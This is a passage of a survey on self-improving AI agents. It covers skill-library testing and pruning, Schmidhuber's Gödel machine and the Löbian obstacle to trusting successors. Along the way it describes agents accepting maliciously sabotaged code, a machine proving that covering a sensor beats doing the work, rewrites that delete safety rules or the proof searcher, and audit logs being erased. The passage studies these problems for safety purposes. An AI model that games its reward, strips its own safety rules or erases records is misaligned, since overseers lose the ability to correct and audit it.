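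When a model works around a fault, the fault stays in the library. *SkillSpec* (2026) warns that capable agents can hide defects in this way, so checking only the final results will miss them. The fault can then go unnoticed until a weaker model uses the skill.

Agents did far worse with deliberately sabotaged code. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular open-source projects to make 371 samples, then asked six models to turn each project into a tool. The best model refused only 7.3% of the time. Telling the models to assess safety first raised that model's refusal rate to 69.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 2.7% to 68.5%, but both still accepted almost a third of the malicious projects.

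Skills go out of date without warning. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) tests agents on 105 software releases, all chosen because they made parts of existing skills wrong. The typical release invalidated 92 lines. Six models were given the skills and the exact code changes, and had to correct the outdated lines while leaving the rest alone. Their scores ranged from 29.9% to 69.7%, based on both the share of outdated lines they changed and the share of their changes that were warranted. GPT-5.4 changed 74.6% of the outdated lines, but only 55.7% of the lines it changed were outdated. Newer models would probably do better.

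Automated checks also miss many cases. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) describes a tool that scanned 49 real skills and caught 12 of the 22 that had gone out of date.

Correct skills can also go unused in a crowded library. *Skill-Use* (2026) placed the right skill among up to 29 irrelevant ones. Most of the drop in performance came as the library grew from one skill to ten, and the model usually failed by using no skill. A search that tries every combination has a different problem, because its work grows steadily with the size of the library.

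### Testing entries before they enter the library

Shang and colleagues checked each new skill before adding it to the agent's active set. A program verified the format, then the agent attempted 14 separate tasks with and without the skill, and a language model looked for invented facts, contradictions and unsafe advice. Finally, they added the skill only if it raised the score of the whole set, since two skills that are harmless alone can give conflicting advice together.

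The team also removed one check at a time. Success in the final round fell from 72% to 62% without the trial runs, 64% without the test of the whole set, 68% without the review and 70% without the format check. These drops amount to one to five tasks, so the ranking of the checks is uncertain. With only fourteen tasks, luck can also decide whether a skill passes.

A library entry can keep its tests after it is admitted. In *SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026), each skill lists what it needs, what it produces, how it can fail, and a check on its output. The agent solved 79.5% of simulated household tasks, but only 38.0% when the system could not add missing checks. The drop is partly due to the design, because the agent's planner relies on the checks.

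A test only helps with the instructions it exercises, and *Skill Coverage* (2026) proposes measuring which instructions are exercised. However, agents sometimes ignore a correct instruction, and then rewriting the skill may not help.

### Versions, provenance and dependency tracing

Versioning keeps the old form of an entry, and provenance records where the entry came from. *SKILL-KD* (2026) shows what can go wrong without them. An agent that answered questions about documents kept editing one rule for extracting numbers to fit the newest case. Links back to the earlier cases let a second agent split the rule into two stable ones: leave out units that the question already specified, and keep currency symbols that appeared in the document. Other edits in the study overwrote useful skills entirely.

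Tracing dependencies is simple when one script calls another, because the code names the function it calls. But a text skill may have absorbed a mistake from an older skill without mentioning that skill. Shang and colleagues note that existing libraries don't record which skills a model had in view when it wrote a new one. In their experiment, they deleted the descendants of harmful skills using records that they say a real system wouldn't have.

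Attempts to reconstruct the links afterwards have had little success. *Graph-of-Skills* (2026) mapped relations among 200 skills and found none for 59 of them. The later *SE-GoS* (2026) could infer dependencies by matching one skill's outputs to another's inputs, but about two thirds of its 1,000 skills did not list these, and it found no dependencies. Song and colleagues passed risk scores from each skill to the skills that depend on it. Removing this feature lowered their agent's score by only about half a point. They attribute the small effect to the planner, which does not yet use the added checks when it selects skills.

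*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes that skills declare their dependencies, as ordinary software packages do. Each version of a skill would list the versions it requires, the versions it conflicts with, and the permissions it needs. An installer could then refuse a new version that needs more permissions than the user allows. An auditor could use the declarations to list everything that a changed skill might affect.

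### Pruning

Removing entries seems to help, but few experiments isolate the effect. In *Selm* (2026), expanding a library from five skills to ten left accuracy on spreadsheet tasks at 17.5%. In the next round, the system added two skills and voted down four, and accuracy rose to 30.0%. Either change could explain the gain.

Song and colleagues tested cleaning more directly. They gave seven agents the same library of 200 skills before and after maintenance, which merged duplicates, retired failing skills and added missing checks. Six agents improved by 0.5 to 2.9 points, and the seventh's score did not change.

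Deciding which skills to remove takes a lot of evidence. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares results with and without each skill, and removes a skill as harmful only when even an optimistic estimate of its benefit is below zero. One skill that it kept had a measured benefit of 0.07 after 310 comparisons. Few skills were removed as harmful. Most were removed because the library was full, when the system discards skills that have shown no benefit. A skill that prevents a rare accident, such as one that checks for a backup before deleting files, might show no benefit in hundreds of comparisons and so be discarded.

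## The Gödel machine: rewriting only after a proof

Compression and trial runs can both let a faulty change through. The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber revised in 2006, changes its code only after proving, from axioms about itself and its environment, that the change will raise its expected future reward. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formulas that refer to themselves. Similarly, the machine's proofs are about a program that includes the proof searcher.

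### The parts of the machine

A Gödel machine is an ordinary computer that runs a program $p$ in time steps from 1 to the end of the machine's lifetime $T$. The program has two parts that run side by side. The initial problem solver interacts with the environment and can be any existing method, such as an algorithm that learns from rewards. The proof searcher looks for improvements to the whole program, including itself.

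A utility function defines what counts as an improvement. Schmidhuber's main example is the expected total reward from now until the end of the lifetime:

$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\Big[\sum_{\tau = time}^{T} r(\tau) \;\Big|\; s, Env\Big]$$

Here $s$ is the complete state of the computer, $Env$ is the state of the environment, and $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$. $E_\mu$ is the average over possible futures, weighted by a probability distribution $\mu$ that describes the environment. The machine need not know $\mu$ exactly, as long as the axioms limit it to a known set. The formula accounts for the reward the machine forgoes while it searches for proofs. A designer could instead choose the worst-case reward or the reward per unit of time.

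The initial program also contains six kinds of axiom, which the searcher may use without proof:

- Hardware axioms describe how each step changes the computer's state. For example, the pointer to the next instruction goes up by one unless the program has to jump elsewhere.
- Reward axioms set the costs of instructions and actions, and the rewards for certain inputs. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1.
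- Environment axioms limit how the outside world can react. They can allow any computable probability distribution or describe a fully predictable world.
- Uncertainty axioms supply ordinary arithmetic, probability theory and rules for handling strings of symbols.
- Initial-state axioms give the contents of memory at the start, including the program's own code.
- Utility axioms define $u$.

Schmidhuber argues that a program can contain a full description of itself without any fundamental problem, even though this may seem circular, because programmers have long known how to write programs that print their own source code.

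### One rewrite, step by step

The searcher tries out short programs, called proof techniques, that produce proofs. A short program can generate a long proof, so this can be much faster than trying every proof in order of length. A technique can read memory and do calculations, but it can build a proof and propose a rewrite only through six special instructions:

- *get-axiom* adds an axiom to the proof.
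- *apply-rule* applies a rule of logic to two earlier lines and adds the result. If the rule does not fit, the machine stops the technique.
- *delete-theorem* removes a line to free memory.
- *state2theorem* reads part of the computer's state and adds what it finds as a fact about a particular moment.
- *set-switchprog* stores a piece of code as the candidate rewrite, which Schmidhuber calls switchprog.
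- *check* tests whether the last line of the proof is a target theorem, which is the kind of statement that permits a rewrite.

Every line these instructions add follows from the axioms or from an observation, so the machine doesn't need to verify the finished proof separately. Reading takes time, so in one example a technique that asks for four bits at step 7,770,000 gets a fact about their values at step 7,775,555. If reading the bits could change them, *state2theorem* does nothing.

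Suppose a technique has written a faster version of a subroutine and stored the code that installs it as switchprog. It must then derive a line of this form:

$$u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1) = 1),\, Env(t_1)] \;>\; u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1) = 0),\, Env(t_1)]$$

The switch bit is a single bit of memory that starts at 0. The symbol $\oplus$ means "the same state, but with this value changed". The left side is the utility at time $t_1$ if the bit is 1 and switchprog takes over. The right side is the utility if the bit is 0 and the current program keeps searching for other rewrites. So the target theorem is that switching has higher utility than continuing to search.

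The time $t_1$ must be in the future because the machine needs time to recognize the theorem and act on it. When the technique calls *check*, the instruction tests whether the last line has the right form and enough time remains before $t_1$. If so, it sets the switch bit to 1, waits until $t_1$ has passed, and transfers control to switchprog. The initial program has no other way to set the bit or run switchprog. Once in control, switchprog may rewrite everything except a few parts that the hardware reserves, such as the clock and the storage for inputs.

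The searcher gives shorter techniques more time. Each technique $w$ has a probability $P(w)$ that decreases with its length. In phase $i$, the searcher runs every technique with a probability of at least $2^{-i}$ for up to $2^i P(w)$ steps. If there are 16 equally likely instructions, a technique of two instructions has a probability of 1/256, so it gets at most one step in phase 8 and 4,096 steps in phase 20.

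Schmidhuber proves that this search takes at most a constant multiple of the time that the fastest suitable technique would need alone. But the constant is $1/P(w)$, which for a technique of 50 instructions is $16^{50}$, or about $10^{60}$. A machine could reduce such delays by improving its own searcher, but it would have to find the first improvement with the original, slow searcher.

### Why an accepted rewrite is optimal

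A system that takes the first improvement it finds can prevent itself from finding a better one. Suppose a machine runs for 100 hours and earns 1 unit of reward per hour. At hour 10 it finds rewrite A, which doubles its earnings but deletes the proof searcher. Switching to A would earn 180 units over the remaining 90 hours. If the searcher would have found rewrite B at hour 20, and B earns 5 units per hour, then rejecting A would earn 410 units over the same 90 hours, 10 before the switch to B and 400 after it.

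Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem applies if the utility function can be written formally and the axioms do not contradict each other. Under these assumptions, whenever the machine proves the target theorem and then executes a switchprog (a program that can rewrite the machine's code), starting that switchprog has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative.

The proof takes only a few lines because the utility of continuing already accounts for every later rewrite the search would find, and for the time the search would take. If the switch bit stays at 0, the current program keeps running, and that program includes the search. In the example, the target theorem for A would require 180 to be greater than 410, so a machine with correct axioms could not prove it.

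The utility of switching to a new program takes into account everything that program will do, including its own later rewrites. Schmidhuber concludes that a single proof covers all levels of self-improvement, and the design doesn't need a separate program to improve the improver.

A "globally optimal" rewrite is optimal only compared with what the current searcher would achieve in the time left, not with the best possible program. If the searcher would not find B until hour 95, continuing to search would earn only 110 units, so the machine could accept A even though B is the better program. When the initial searcher is slow, many mediocre rewrites are optimal in this sense.

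### Which improvements a machine could prove

To prove that a rewrite is better than continuing its search, the machine needs some information about what that search would find. Schmidhuber gives two examples in which this is easy.

Suppose a rewrite would double the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. If $10^{12}$ steps of the machine's lifetime remain and the subroutine would use a tenth of them, the rewrite saves $5 \times 10^{10}$ steps. Installing it takes a million steps, so it saves 50,000 times as many steps as it uses. The machine has to prove that switching has higher utility than keeping the old code, but it doesn't have to calculate either utility. Nor does it have to predict what the search will find, because the faster searcher can find the same things sooner. It does have to prove that the new code gives the same results as the old, and that the saved time can bring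 in some reward.

In the other example, the initial solver is a very general method with an extremely long setup phase, and the environment gives the most reward for pressing a lever repeatedly. With suitable axioms, a short proof shows that the machine should interrupt the setup and start pressing. No later discovery could beat constant pressing, so the machine can again ignore what its search might find.

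Many good changes are harder to prove useful than these. A new planning method may help with some tasks and hurt others, and a proof would have to weigh the gains against the losses using only the axioms about the environment. Schmidhuber expects limited rewrites to be easier to prove useful than total ones. In his example, a machine-controlled agent has an empty fridge at 8 p.m., and the shops close at 8:30. The agent could prove that it should leave now without working out the best route.

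He also describes a relaxed version of the target theorem, with $\geq$ in place of $>$, and a matching optimality theorem holds for it. The machine then accepts a change once it has proved that the change will not make things worse. This would allow a cleaner or faster routine whose benefit the machine cannot prove, but also changes with no benefit. If the utility function gives no value to readable code, a rewrite that scrambles the code could pass as long as it does not reduce reward.

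### Limits that Schmidhuber acknowledges

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine must therefore ignore some real improvements, even with unlimited computing power. With limited resources, it must also ignore any change that it cannot prove to be an improvement in the time and memory available. Schmidhuber adds that one can construct environments and utility functions for which the machine never proves any target theorem.

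Rice's theorem shows that no general procedure can decide every interesting question about what programs compute. Schmidhuber considers it mostly irrelevant to the Gödel machine, because it concerns infinite classes of functions, whereas a real machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited lifetime. He takes hardware errors more seriously, and suggests that because of them a realistic version would treat its theorems as true only with some probability.

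Schmidhuber argues that these limits should not worry anyone, because humans cannot do much either when no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists. This is too strong, since programmers improve software every day by relying on tests, and DreamCoder's library made it far better at its tasks without a proof that any new function would help. A Gödel machine could not make such changes until it had proved them useful.

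### What the guarantee depends on

The optimality theorem assumes consistent axioms because anything follows from a contradiction, so a machine with inconsistent axioms could prove the target theorem for any rewrite. But consistency does not guarantee that the machine's conclusions are true. Suppose the hardware axioms are consistent but describe a disk that never fails. The machine could then validly prove that deleting its backups frees space without risking any data, and the first disk failure after the deletion would destroy it.

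The guarantee also covers only what the utility function measures. In the reward example above, the machine gains 3 units whenever two input bits are both 1, which the designer may intend as a signal that a task is finished. If a robot could set those bits by covering a sensor, and the axioms were detailed enough to reveal this, the machine could prove that covering the sensor earns more reward than doing the work. This would be objective hacking, even though the proof is valid. Schmidhuber describes a related case in which repeating one action as fast as possible earns the most reward, so the machine might delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. He calls such environments uninteresting, but a poorly designed reward could turn an ordinary environment into one.

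People often asked Schmidhuber whether the machine could switch to a bogus utility function that promises huge rewards. Those rewards alone would not be enough, because the machine may replace its utility function only after proving that the replacement is better according to the old one. The same rule protects a mistaken utility function. If the designers forgot to penalize some kind of damage, the machine would have no reason to add the penalty later, and it would judge any proposed correction by the flawed function.

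The proof searcher and *check* are part of the program, so switchprog can rewrite them too. The initial checker, the axioms and the hardware form the trusted base for the first rewrite. After that, the machine may use a different checker or even stop requiring proofs. Schmidhuber argues that the first proof already took these consequences into account, and he expects most rewrites to speed up parts of the searcher without abandoning proof. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, raises the separate problem of how far a machine can trust its successor's proofs.

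### The same limits in a wider class of programs

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang connect the Gödel machine to what they call introspective self-improvement programs. Such a program can recover its own source code, simulate itself for a limited number of steps, evaluate the result, and output a modified version of its code. The evaluation could be a proof, a benchmark score or something else. A theorem by Stephen Kleene guarantees that such programs exist.

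To make the two designs match, the paper specifies both the evaluation and the modification step. The evaluation accepts a change only if the simulation contains a valid proof of Schmidhuber's target theorem and time $t_1$ has not yet passed. The modification step is a proof searcher like Schmidhuber's. The paper then proves that every Gödel machine has a matching introspective program, and vice versa. Matching programs start with the same code, make the same rewrites in the same order, and behave the same way between rewrites, so the optimality theorem also applies to the introspective programs.

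This equivalence follows largely from the setup, since the two acceptance rules are the same by definition. The comparison counts simulated steps but not the extra time a real computer would spend on the simulation. The equivalence also does not make either kind of program easier to build.

A more practical result is that, for any part of an introspective program's code, some sequence of edits rewrites that part. If the designers write a safety rule into the code, the program can therefore reach a version without it. They could have the evaluator reject such edits, but the evaluator is also code that the program can rewrite. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a rule is unconditional only if something outside the program enforces it, such as hardware or a separate system that the program cannot write to. The result shows that such edits are possible, but a particular machine may never make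 them. It also applies to the Gödel machine, whose axioms sit in memory that the machine can rewrite.

### Attempts to build one

Schmidhuber's paper gives implementation details mainly where readers might doubt that the design could work. Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in his group, later tried to build the machine. In *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011), he and Schmidhuber wrote that they knew of no earlier full implementation and identified three problems with the original specification. The utility function sums rewards over future time steps, which is hard to turn into code. The target theorem mentions the switch bit but not switchprog, the code that the decision is about. The specification also leaves unclear how the computer's state represents the environment, its probabilities, the lifetime and the rewards.

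Their solution uses continuations, which are data structures that describe what a program will do next. The revised theorem compares two continuations of the same state:

$$u_{\bar{s}}(s, \{\text{wait until } t;\ \text{switchprog}\}) \;>\; u_{\bar{s}}(s, \{\text{scheduler}\})$$

The scheduler is the routine that alternates between the solver and the searcher, so the right-hand side represents carrying on as before. The state $s$ is an expected future state of the machine, and $\bar{s}$ is the state in which the machine evaluates it. The subscript shows that the utility function always comes from $\bar{s}$. If it came from $s$, a rewrite could change the utility function and then pass under the new one.

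Steunebrink and Schmidhuber describe adding a proof searcher to an existing program as always harmless. The search might take half the processing time, but a computer twice as fast would make up for that. They add that a badly chosen utility function would lead the machine toward a "poor" program. The extra searcher is therefore harmless only if the utility function captures what the owner wants.

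The next year, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2012) worked out what a program needs to inspect itself while running, in the book chapter *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation*. It must be able to read and change the current values of its variables and its continuation at any moment. They designed a small interpreter that runs programs step by step and stores both the variable values and the continuation as ordinary data. Each step took about 20 nanoseconds on a typical 2009 computer, so a program had about 50 million chances per second to stop and inspect itself.

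The interpreter's basic functions stay fixed. According to the chapter, self-modification has to end somewhere because a program cannot change the processor's instruction set. In his original argument for optimality, Schmidhuber stressed that the machine contains no unmodifiable software. A small fixed core gives up some of that freedom, but it helps an auditor because that part of the trusted base stays the same after every rewrite.

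In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, Steunebrink considered the technical problem of self-inspection solved. He was still working on describing the system's rules of operation inside a program it runs, and he named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. It was also unclear how well automated theorem provers would cope. They usually assume that what they reason about stays the same while they work, but a Gödel machine has to reason about running code that includes the prover itself. He warned that a machine that modifies its own running software may have "no way back". He was not optimistic about writing such a program, starting it and waiting, and thought that people might have to supervise, test and correct growing systems.

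Michael Zhang, a doctoral student at Toronto, makes a more basic objection: the problem solver is little more than a starting point, so the proof searcher has to do the hard part, and assuming that one exists "almost feels like cheating". Proof software has become far more powerful since Steunebrink's attempts, which weakens this objection, but even a stronger searcher has to be given axioms. A machine that writes software for customers would need a formal description of what customers will ask for and how they will react, detailed enough to prove that a change raises future reward, and nobody has such a description. According to Zhang and colleagues, no deployed system has convincingly improved its own ability to improve.

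### The record it would leave

A Gödel machine would give an auditor unusually good evidence of why it accepted a change. When it switches, its memory holds the code of switchprog, the time $t_1$ and a proof of the target theorem. Each line of the proof is an axiom, a reading of the machine's state, or the result of applying a rule to earlier lines. An auditor could check the lines with separate software, without trusting the searcher or repeating its search. Checking the readings would also require a copy of the machine's state from the time of each reading.

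The target theorem gives much less information about what the new version can do. It establishes that one utility is higher than another, but not by how much or which effects make it higher. A rewrite that speeds up sorting and one that opens a network connection would be justified by theorems of the same form. To tell them apart, the auditor would have to read switchprog or follow the proof, which could be very long.

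The record of the proof might also disappear. The searcher clears the proof whenever it starts a new technique, *delete-theorem* removes lines along the way, and switchprog can overwrite what remains. If the utility function gives no value to old proofs, the machine might even prove that deleting them is useful because it frees memory. Schmidhuber's design has no permanent log, but the hardware already protects the clock and the inputs and could protect a log in the same way. Before the switch, *check* could copy the proof and switchprog into that log.

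The log would also need to include the axioms and the utility function in force at each rewrite, because the machine may change both. Schmidhuber expects that it might add proved theorems to its axioms to save time. An auditor with only the original axioms could wrongly reject a later proof that relied on those theorems, or would have to prove them again.

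## Why a system struggles to prove its successor trustworthy

A Gödel machine can replace its own proof searcher, so it may have to judge a program that will go on to prove things and rewrite itself. To justify accepting such a program, the machine could try to show that the program acts only on what it has proved, and that what it has proved is true. If the old and new programs reason from the same consistent axioms, a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that the machine cannot prove the second claim in general.

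### Löb's theorem

Let $T$ be a formal theory (a set of axioms and rules of proof) strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Löb's theorem states that if $T$ proves the statement "if $T$ proves φ, then φ", then $T$ proves φ.

Let φ be the claim that a certain sorting routine always returns a sorted list. The statement "if $T$ proves that the routine always sorts, then it always sorts" expresses confidence in $T$, but $T$ can prove it only if $T$ also proves that the routine always sorts. Suppose the routine is broken and returns every list unchanged. $T$ can prove that it fails by working through what it does to the list [2, 1]. If $T$ also proved the statement, it would prove both that the routine always sorts and that it doesn't, and from that contradiction it could prove anything.

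The proof is short. Write $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ proves φ". A theory like $T$ can express sentences that refer to themselves, so it contains a sentence ψ that amounts to "if $T$ proves this sentence, then φ". Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, sets out the derivation, which in outline goes like this:

1. Assume that $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$.
2. If $T$ proves ψ, then $T$ proves $\Box\psi \to \varphi$, because that is what ψ says.
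3. If $T$ proves ψ, then $T$ also proves $\Box\psi$, because checking a finished proof is a calculation that $T$ can reproduce.
4. So if $T$ proves ψ, it proves φ. $T$ can carry out this reasoning itself, which means that it proves $\Box\psi \to \Box\varphi$.
5. With the assumption in step 1, $T$ proves $\Box\psi \to \varphi$.
6. But that is ψ, so $T$ has now proved ψ, and therefore $\Box\psi$ as well.
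7. From steps 5 and 6, $T$ proves φ.

Gödel's result that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency is a special case of Löb's theorem. Let φ be "0 = 1". Then "if $T$ proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" means that $T$ never proves 0 = 1, since 0 = 1 is false. By Löb's theorem, if $T$ proved this, it would also prove 0 = 1 and so be inconsistent.

### How the theorem blocks a successor

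In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, analyzed programs that build other programs. An agent "tiles" if it will approve building agents much like itself, with the same goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

Suppose an agent takes an action only if $T$ proves that the action keeps a customer database intact. One of its possible actions is to switch on a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same $T$. The agent can read the successor's source code and prove that it follows the rule. The rest of the argument should be easy. For any action $b$ that the successor takes:

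1. $T$ proves that $b$ keeps the database intact, because the successor acts only on such proofs.
2. If $T$ proves that $b$ keeps the database intact, then it does.
3. So $b$ keeps the database intact.

The agent must prove step 2 in $T$ for every action, since it doesn't know which ones the successor will take. By Löb's theorem, $T$ proves step 2 only for actions that it already proves harmless. If $T$ proved step 2 for all actions, it would also prove that erasing the database keeps it intact, and the rule would permit every action. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, arises even though the agent knows exactly how its successor works, and even if the successor is an exact copy.

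The agent could avoid step 2 by working out everything the successor will do and proving each action harmless beforehand, but then the successor would be of little use. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarizes work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, who argue that an agent able to predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. They call reasoning about a successor without such detailed predictions Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. *Vingean reflection* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers did not know which moves it would make against Garry Kasparov, but they had good reason to think it would play to win because they understood how it searched for moves. Fallenstein and Soares add that expected utility maximization, the standard model of rational choice, does not capture this kind of reasoning.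 They use proof-based agents as the best formal model available, while conceding that real agents are unlikely to rely on proofs alone.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff chose proof because small risks add up over a long series of edits. If each edit has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one in 1,000 edits is 63%. Testing each edit on sample problems leaves some of this risk, whereas a proof adds none if its axioms are true.

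### Ways around the obstacle and what they cost

The straightforward repair is to give the successor a weaker theory. Let $T{+}1$ be $T$ with the added axiom that whatever $T$ proves is true, let $T{+}2$ add the same axiom about $T{+}1$, and so on. Löb's theorem does not stop a theory from proving a weaker one sound, so an agent that uses $T{+}3$ can approve a successor that uses $T{+}2$. After three handovers, the current agent uses plain $T$ and cannot approve a successor that also uses $T$. Each generation can also prove less than the one before. Starting from an infinitely high level doesn't help, because every descending chain of levels is finite.

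Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions in which the chain of agents never ends and no agent's theory becomes weaker than a fixed $T$. In one of them, theory $n$ implies that whatever theory $n+1$ proves is true, provided $n$ does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the usual axioms of set theory. Each theory can prove this condition for its own $n$ by calculation, so each agent can approve the next. But none can prove that the condition holds for every $n$, which blocks the argument that would make the theories inconsistent. However, the first theory proves the strange result that some number does encode such a proof, and so that ZF is inconsistent.

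The other construction adds an unspecified whole number $k$ to the theory. If $k$ is above zero, a proof of a claim shows that the claim holds with $k$ reduced by one. When the successor proves an action safe for $k$ steps, its parent may conclude that the action is safe for $k-1$ steps. An outside observer can see that $k$ may be arbitrarily large, but the agent cannot prove that $k$ is above zero, and it is hard to say what $k$ would mean to the agent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe their constructions as partial solutions, which they extend to environments that are predictable but partly unknown, and only very crudely to uncertain ones.

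*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) starts from a simpler case, in which a machine builds an assistant that only proves theorems. The assistant reports that it has proved $A$, a statement that would permit some action. The machine knows that the assistant uses the same theory as it does and makes no mistakes, yet it cannot conclude $A$ from the report. It has to get the proof and check every line, even though it knows the check will succeed.

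Weaver shows that it isn't enough to let the machine act on "$A$ is provable" whenever it may act on $A$. The machine might prove "either $A$ is true or $A$ is provable", which ought to permit the action but has neither of the permitted forms. His solution adds the concept of an assertible statement, roughly one with a perfect rational justification. Under the axioms, $A$ implies "$A$ is assertible", but not the reverse. The theory can then prove that all its own theorems are assertible, and Löb's theorem causes no trouble because "assertible" does not imply "true". A separate rule lets the machine treat "$A$ is assertible" as permission for whatever $A$ permits.

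Weaver's logic drops the principle that every statement is either true or false, at least for statements about assertibility. More importantly, trust now rests on the rule about permission instead of on the theory, and the machine's designers have to vouch for that rule. The base axioms must also be true, not just consistent. Weaver gives an example of a consistent theory with a false axiom that proves "0 = 1 is assertible". Since everything follows from 0 = 1, the rule would let a machine with that theory do anything.

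A successor that acts by itself is harder to approve than an assistant, because the parent has to accept all of its future judgments at once. Weaver's solution requires each agent to prove a nested statement about its goal, such as "it is assertible that it is assertible that the goal is met", with one fewer layer for each new agent. The number of layers must keep falling forever, which no ordinary whole number can do, so Weaver uses symbols with no definite value. He calls this nonstandard and doubts that the problem, as posed, has a standard solution. He also mentions a much simpler option, in which the successor may think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

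Ahrenbach instead changes the model of the reasoner. Löb's argument works for any notion of belief or knowledge that meets a few conditions, including positive introspection, which means that an agent that believes something also believes that it believes it. Several standard logics of knowledge and belief meet all these conditions if agents can think about self-referential sentences, and Ahrenbach shows that these logics then become inconsistent. The two replacement logics drop positive introspection, and one of them adds a rule that an agent can't believe something while also believing that it doesn't know it.

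This does not help an agent that relies on formal proofs, which satisfy the condition automatically, as in step 3 of the derivation above. Ahrenbach's logics also keep the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, and an older argument, the knower paradox, uses that axiom to derive a contradiction without introspection. The argument concerns the sentence "the agent does not know this sentence". If the agent knew it, it would be true, and so the agent would not know it. The sentence is therefore true, and this reasoning proves it. But agents in these logics know everything that is provable, so the agent does know it, which is a contradiction. The new logics avoid Löb's theorem, but they still cannot consistently include every self-referential sentence.

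An agent could also accept a high probability, rather than a proof, that its successor is trustworthy. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves, but Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of this kind for agents that maximize expected utility. However, a probable judgment can leave some risk at every step, which proof was meant to avoid.

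### Undecidability and cost are different problems

People often confuse the Löbian obstacle with Rice's theorem, which shows that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given non-trivial property. For example, no tool can correctly determine for every program whether it will ever delete a file. But the theorem doesn't rule out a tool that handles many programs and answers "don't know" for the rest, and a programmer can choose to write only programs that the tool can handle. Restricting the successor's design in this way can avoid the limit set by Rice's theorem. It does not by itself remove the Löbian obstacle, because the agent in the database example already knows all it needs to know about the successor's design.

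A separate problem is that a proof may exist but be too long to find or write down. Weaver describes a case that involves both problems, in which a machine has a short proof that a proof of $A$ exists, but the proof of $A$ is astronomically long. A fast enough computer could prove $A$ by writing out the long proof, but no amount of computing power would let a consistent theory prove that everything it proves is true.

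### Whether the obstacle matters in practice

Critics of this research point out that program analysis routinely proves useful facts about software. One common method groups a program's possible states into a finite number of sets, lists every move between sets that might be possible, and checks whether any path leads to a forbidden set. The list can include moves that the program never makes, so the method sometimes rejects a safe program, but it does not accept an unsafe one. A self-modifying agent could choose successors that such methods can analyze, or require every edit to come with a proof that it is safe. The critics add that humans predict their own behavior reasonably well without running into Löb's theorem.

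Defenders reply that their concern is whether the reasoner can be trusted, which has little to do with how much can be proved. Program analysis follows what particular code does, but a parent agent must approve a successor that will design further successors by methods nobody has thought of yet. The parent can argue only that each successor will build the next one carefully. Anyone who says "we are safe if the system accepts only proven edits" also assumes that whatever the system proves is true. People readily make this assumption about the system, but the system cannot make it about itself.

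Both sides are right about some edits. The critics' point holds when an agent replaces a slow sorting routine with a faster one, because it can prove that the two give the same results without any claim about its own reliability. It also holds when a successor might try to write outside one folder and the operating system prevents this. The proof is then about the operating system, so it covers even a successor that reasons badly. The defenders' point holds when safety depends on conclusions the successor has yet to reach, such as whether a new kind of action could harm the database, because the parent cannot check them in advance.

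The Gödel machine falls between these cases. Its target theorem compares making a rewrite with continuing unchanged, so the machine need not prove that either is good. A participant in the online discussion *AI reflection problem* noticed that this avoids some of the difficulty, but that the machine might, oddly, accept a change into a certain program through its own rewriting procedure and reject replacement by the same program through any other means.

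Nobody has shown that the obstacle holds back a working system. Agents that rewrite themselves based on benchmark scores don't have to prove anything about their successors, so Löb's theorem doesn't constrain them, though they do face the accumulating risk that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted to avoid. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff admit that their model is very far from a realistic AI. They compare it to working out how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power, which a chess programmer should be able to do even though it isn't enough to build Deep Blue. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a solution for ideal provers may be of little use to systems that never use proof.

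Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers can avoid the mathematical problems of infinite sets because the universe is finite and finite definitions are adequate for it. In a finite world a machine could in principle check every case, but there would usually be far too many to check in practice, so the obstacle becomes computation instead of logic. Hibbard also proposes estimating and minimizing the probability of failure where proof is too difficult.

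### Moving the checker outside

The obstacle arises when a system vouches for its own reasoning, so an obvious remedy is to have something else do it. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes programs that may change how their own language works, provided that each change passes a gate, where a small, independent proof checker examines the proof that comes with the change. The program therefore never has to prove that its own reasoning is sound. In one demonstration, a change gives meaning to expressions that use a number as a function, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24. The gate accepts this change because there is a proof that existing programs behave as before. It refuses a change that doubles every numerical result because no such proof exists.

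The *climber* program on Reservoir, the package index for the proof language Lean, applies the idea to the rules of proof. It starts with a very simple logic. A language model can propose new rules, and Lean admits a rule only if it comes with a proof that it never leads to a false statement. One rule that passes is "if the starting logic proves φ, then φ". The extended logic can then prove that the starting logic is consistent, which the starting logic cannot prove about itself.

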